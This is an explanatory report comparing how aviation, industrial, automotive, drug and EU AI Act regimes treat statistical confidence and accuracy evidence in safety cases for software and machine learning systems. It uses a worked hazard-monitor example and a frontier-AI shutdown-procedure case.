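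In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. They require strong evidence or a controllable assumption before marking a claim true or false. In their example, a machine learning tool finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do with the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection remains uncertain. The method makes clear what evidence is missing, but not whether a doubt is 1% or 40%. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases.

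### A safety case for a frontier AI model

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence for one of the most advanced general-purpose models. They used the earlier Assurance 2.0 rules and a published template for arguing that a model cannot give serious help to cyberattackers. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the template relies partly on the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared.

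The developer must detect the attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and shut the model down within one more day. Each step needs evidence and a reason to trust that evidence, and the argument also needs a reason to believe that the three steps are enough, which makes seven elements in total. Barrett and colleagues gave these elements illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of about 17%, while adding up the doubts leaves a confidence of zero.

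The 17% comes from invented inputs, so it doesn't describe a real developer. The more important result is that 95% confidence in this small part of the case requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements. An argument with 70 such elements would require about 99.93% in each. Nobody has a track record long enough to support that much confidence on questions like whether executives would shut down a profitable model within a day.

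The argument remains weak under the newer rules. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and concluded that multiplication is correct here because each step depends on the one before it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that making several arguments for the same claim might help. If the developer had a second, independent and equally good way of detecting attacks, confidence in detection would rise from 48% to 73%, but overall confidence would reach only 26%.

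Barrett and colleagues also simulated a panel of 50 experts with the language model GPT-4o mini to make the input probabilities easier to reproduce. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. Those questions covered general events, so the result provides little evidence of how well a simulated panel would judge a developer's shutdown procedure.

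A safety case can also include the probability in the claim itself. The claim "The model poses no unacceptable risk" is either true or false, and an assessor has to judge how much to doubt it. An assessor may be able to support "The chance of a loss above a stated sum is at most 1%" with more confidence, because it allows some failures. The hazard monitor's target of 1 in 1,000 already has this form, and the developer can test it directly.

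Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that these calculations are more useful for comparing options than for producing a trustworthy overall figure. In the seven-element example, resolving a doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, compared with 20% for resolving a doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure. A developer with time to investigate only one of these doubts should probably choose detection, unless it would take much more work.

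## What evidence do certification bodies accept?

Regulators disagree about what counts as evidence in a safety case. A test of 3,000 demands with no failures would carry little weight for conventional flight software. Under IEC 61508 it could support a claim about existing software, while US drug regulators would normally want a stricter error rate. The EU AI Act requires some systems to be accurate but does not specify how accurate they must be or how confident the developer must be in that accuracy.

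### Why flight software has no failure probability

Aircraft engineers calculate failure rates for hardware but not for software. Regulators in Europe and the United States accept software whose developers follow DO-178C, the industry's guidance, which sets five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, and 26 at Level D, where the effects would be minor. The objectives include tracing code to requirements, testing it against those requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise.

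One reason for this approach is that nobody could measure a low enough failure probability for software. Showing that a program meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take 340,000 years of testing. The committee behind DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, examined ways of estimating the probability of remaining errors and found none trustworthy enough. A weaker reason is that software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design faults. It is weaker because even a fixed program has a failure probability.

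Regulators therefore infer reliability from the care that went into development. In Bayesian terms, meeting the objectives supports a high prior probability that the software has no dangerous faults. But regulators don't ask for that probability, so nobody can check whether it is well calibrated.

Meeting the objectives also mainly shows that the code does what its requirements say, which doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software pushed the nose down as designed, in response to readings from one faulty sensor.

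This approach doesn't carry over easily to a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set automatically during training, and no engineer can trace a weight to a requirement. The developer usually can't argue that the network has no faults either, because its test results show some errors.

### What EASA asks of machine learning

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which applies the same discipline to data and training. The agency developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the resulting "W-shaped" process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. The W adds steps for machine learning in the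 middle:

1. The developer collects and labels separate datasets for training, validation and testing, according to the requirements.
2. The developer decides in advance how to train the model and how to choose among candidates.
3. The developer trains candidates and picks one without using the test data.
4. The chosen model goes through the test data, and its failures feed into the safety assessment.
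5. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as well.
6. A separate check confirms that the developer used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

The fifth step matters because engineers often simplify a network to fit a smaller processor, and the test result may not hold for the simplified version. Cima and colleagues also discuss software that detects unfamiliar inputs during flight, since a performance guarantee covers only inputs like those the developer planned for.

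EASA turned these ideas into objectives in a concept paper. Issue 02, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Among other things, it asks applicants for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse a model might perform on new inputs than on its training data.

A simple bound of this kind shows why they are often useless. If a network's true error rate is above ε, its chance of getting n random examples right is less than (1 − ε)^n. But training picks one network from a huge number of possible ones, H, and any of the bad ones might fit the examples by luck. The chance that at least one does is at most H(1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to δ, the chance of a wrong conclusion that the assessor will accept, gives approximately

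$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A small network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, can take 2^8,000,000 forms, so ln H is about 5.5 million. If it classified a million training images perfectly, the bound on its error rate would be about 550%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 5.5 billion images.

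Testing the finished network on fresh data avoids the problem. With only one network to consider, H is 1, ln H is zero, and the formula gives about 3,000 examples, as does the rule of three. Some bounds based on training performance are tighter, such as those for networks that developers can compress heavily, but they are still usually much looser than bounds from a test on fresh data. An applicant can therefore support the number better with a held-out test, and use the theory to explain why the test data must stay out of training.

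None of this is settled law, and EASA describes Issue 02 as a usable first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, although it can refer to the document in individual certification projects. EASA has since opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 03, which would extend the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. In September, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "Proposed" in a paper it gave to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

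EASA is developing the binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

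### Industrial machines and road vehicles

IEC 61508 also classes software faults as systematic. Its main route to approval resembles aviation's, in that the developer uses techniques the standard recommends for the SIL in question. The standard also accepts software that is proven in use, and the demand table in Part 7 gives a statistical method for judging it. A statistical method can apply to systematic faults because the inputs that trigger them can arrive at random. However, the annex containing the table is only guidance, so a developer who relies on the table alone has not shown compliance with the rest of the standard.

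The 2010 edition, still current, gives little help with AI. It lists AI as a way of correcting faults during operation and recommends against that use above SIL 1. ISO and IEC filled part of the gap in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and assess it.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but the developer can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
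- **Class III:** no known set of methods is enough.

The report also separates AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers or has an indirect effect on safety. The hazard monitor makes safety decisions, and its developer would probably argue for Class II, with testing and a backup sensor among the extra methods.

A technical report contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply them, and its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. It was still in draft in early 2025. A developer who cites it should therefore state the part and version, and a certifier should check whether that version was published.

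ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI, manage its datasets, analyse the causes of its errors and plan monitoring after release. They then combine the evidence in an argument that the remaining risk is reasonable, much like a safety case.

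ISO/PAS 8800 sets no single accuracy figure or confidence level for all systems. Developers derive these from the vehicle's safety analysis. Under ISO 21448, they also set validation targets, such as a distance to drive, to show whether the vehicle meets its acceptance criteria. This is more flexible than a fixed figure, but two manufacturers can follow the same document and test to very different levels of confidence.

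### Drug trials and the FDA

In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in detail how it would judge a Bayesian claim. The document concerns drugs, not AI, but similar questions apply to a hazard monitor. It is a draft for comment, marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain only non-binding recommendations.

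A company first states what would count as success. For a Bayesian trial, the criterion usually has the form

$$P(d > a) > c$$

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts and c is the required posterior probability. The equivalent for the hazard monitor is a probability of more than 95% that it misses at most 1 hazard in 1,000. The FDA describes three ways of choosing the thresholds.

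One option is to set c so that an ineffective drug would succeed no more than 2.5% of the time, the usual maximum for a conventional trial. Case A would fail by that standard, because a monitor exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of detecting all 3,000 hazards. To pass, the developer would need the monitor to detect 3,688 hazards without a miss.

If the prior is an accurate summary of earlier evidence, the company can also treat the posterior as the probability that the drug works. A posterior probability of 98% then means a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, and the company has to decide whether that is small enough in the circumstances. Alternatively, it can weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

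The choice affects which errors the company has to report. Under the first approach, it simulates trials of an ineffective drug and counts how many succeed. Under the others, if the FDA agrees, it can report how often the conclusion of a successful trial would be correct. These figures can differ greatly. With the prior from the monitor's previous version, a monitor at the limit passes 20% of the time, but only about 2% of approved monitors would miss their target if the prior is accurate.

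In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) reports the statistician Frank Harrell's objection that tying Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates causes confusion, because a decision-maker needs the probability that this particular drug works. Harrell is right if everyone trusts the prior. A certifier who doubts the developer's prior has good reason to ask for both that probability and the long-run error rate, since the 20% error rate doesn't depend on the prior being true. As a middle course, the FDA suggests repeating the simulations with assumptions more pessimistic than the prior's.

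### How the FDA treats earlier evidence

The FDA wants companies to specify and justify a prior before the trial. It also wants them to set rules for choosing sources before they search for them, so that they can't keep only the favourable studies, and to show how much the prior affects the result. The main analysis for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, included data from an earlier trial.

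Earlier evidence usually needs to be given less than full weight. The FDA gives the example of a drug that works in adults and is now being tested in children. If the adult results counted in full, they could meet the success criterion before any child took part, and might outweigh whatever the new trial found.

The same thing would happen with the hazard monitor. At full weight, the previous version's 10,000 clean results would give more than 99.99% confidence that the retrained version met the target before anyone tested it. If the new version then missed six of 3,000 hazards, twice the permitted rate, the posterior probability that it met the target would still be 97%.

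The 20% weight used earlier for the hazard monitor is a discount that stays the same whatever the new test shows. A mixture prior combines the old record with a second, less favourable prior, and the result relies less on the old record when the new data disagree with it. How well this works depends on the second prior. The table starts from equal weights and shows how much weight the discounted old record keeps after the new test.

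| Second prior | Weight on the old record after one miss | After ten misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| Expects about 1 miss in 200 | 80% | 7% |

The uniform prior gives almost no protection. It spreads its probability over miss rates as high as 50% or 90%, so it predicts ten misses in 3,000 even less well than the old record does. The other prior realistically describes a monitor damaged by retraining, so ten misses are strong evidence in its favour. The protection has a drawback in case B, where confidence falls from 96% to 93% and the monitor no longer passes.

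Expert elicitation has a small role in the draft. The FDA says a formal exercise may help decide how much to borrow from earlier evidence. It says companies should first consult the agency about the exercise's scope and fix the method in advance. For the monitor, that would mean asking engineers how much a result from the old version should count, rather than whether the new version is safe.

The FDA deals with AI in medical devices separately. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software, it asks for performance on independent test data, with confidence intervals and results for relevant patient groups. It also has guidance on Bayesian statistics in device trials, which has been final since 2010. A developer of diagnostic AI should start from those documents, because the 2026 draft doesn't apply to devices.

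### The EU AI Act's accuracy duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The Act doesn't specify those thresholds or a confidence level.

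A provider could therefore comply with the wording of Article 15 by declaring an accuracy of 99.97%, the measured figure in case B, without saying that the test does not rule out a miss rate of 1.5 in 1,000. Whether a regulator would accept that depends on how it interprets "appropriate".

Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them at the European Commission's request, which lists accuracy as one of ten subjects to cover. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding duty. A standard could make declared accuracies much easier to compare by requiring confidence intervals, without setting one accuracy figure for every product.

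The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly give the EU more time. The delay is useful for accuracy if the standards bodies use it to finish the missing standard.

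The amendments matter even more for the hazard monitor, because they took machinery and its AI safety components out of the rules that apply directly to high-risk systems. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague, with no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

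The monitor's developer has avoided a duty on accuracy, but that duty set no numerical threshold. The loss of a direct legal duty to keep records may matter more, because assessors can't learn from the monitor's misses if nobody records them.

### Turning the duty into a test

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has developed an audit catalogue that gives the accuracy duty a statistical form. Its joint venture TRUSTIFAI helps to offer the audits. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explain that a developer needs three things:

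- a definition of where the system will operate, including how to draw random samples from those conditions
- minimum performance requirements, based on the risks
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples

The sampling method has to be part of the definition because the mix of test cases changes the accuracy figure. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, 80% of a factory's metal parts are blue and the rest red. A scratch detector that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong would score 80% on a random sample, but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

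The test starts from the assumption that the system is not good enough, and the system passes only if its results are strong enough to reject that assumption. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the system gets 94% of its test cases right. With 100 cases, a system at the minimum would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the system fails. With 200 cases, the figure is 3.2%, and the system passes.

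For the hazard monitor, this is the Clopper-Pearson calculation in another form, so case A passes and case B fails, as before.

Schweighofer and colleagues ask for stricter individual tests when a system has several requirements, to limit the chance of any false pass. With separate requirements for day and night, each test would use a 2.5% level and need 3,688 clean hazards, or 7,376 in total. If the monitor must pass both tests, 2,995 for each would be sufficient, because a monitor that is inadequate at night has at most a 5% chance of passing the night test at the ordinary level, however it performs by day. The correction is necessary when one success among several attempts is enough, such as when a developer tests ten models and submits the best.

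The auditors look at much more than the final score because they have found mistakes that a binomial test would not reveal. Some developers put images from one video sequence into both the training and the test data. Others trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries but meant to sell it across Europe. Some imitated operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing the real ones.

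A published medical study contained a similar error. Researchers randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets, so the same patients appeared in both. The model could recognise patients instead of pneumonia, and it did worse once the researchers kept each patient's X-rays in a single set.

Two parts of the scheme still depend on judgement. Nobody can define the operating conditions entirely in mathematics, so Schweighofer and colleagues rely on how an "average informed user" would read the definition. They also base the strictness of the test on the residual risk that the developers are willing to bear, although with the hazard monitor the workers bear that risk.

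Schweighofer and colleagues state that the certificate is not part of an accredited scheme or of the assessment that the AI Act requires, though they expect it to meet the upcoming standards. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the full catalogue is not public, so other auditors can't apply it or check how strict it is.

### Where the regimes agree and conflict

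| Regime | Confidence level for the main claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | None | In use |
| EASA on machine learning | No single level for all systems | Concept papers, with binding rules still in preparation |
| IEC 61508 | 95% and 99% in the optional demand table | Third edition expected in early 2027 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Published in 2024 |
| FDA on Bayesian drug trials | Depends on the trial, with a 2.5% error rate as the conventional limit | Draft of January 2026 |
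| EU AI Act | None | Accuracy duty postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue | Usually 95% | Private certificate |

Despite these differences, the regimes that deal with machine learning or statistical evidence require many of the same preparations. The developer should describe the conditions of use, fix the criteria before the decisive test, keep the evidence independent and document how the system was developed. No regime accepts a good score alone. Developers can reuse most of this work when they apply to another regulator.

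Certification bodies disagree most about earlier evidence. IEC 61508 requires the system to be identical, so the old monitor's 10,000 clean results cannot be counted after retraining. The FDA would let a drug company use comparable evidence with reduced weight, and the monitor passes in case B only if its earlier results are counted this way. The FDA's approach wastes less information, but it needs a reviewer who can judge how much weight the earlier evidence should get, and few machine safety assessors have had to do that.

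Regulators also disagree about updates. Aviation and industrial assessors normally want a changed system to repeat the affected parts of the certification process. For medical devices, the FDA can approve a plan that lists future changes to an AI model and the tests each change must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan would suit a monitor that needs regular retraining, as long as every new version is tested on fresh data.
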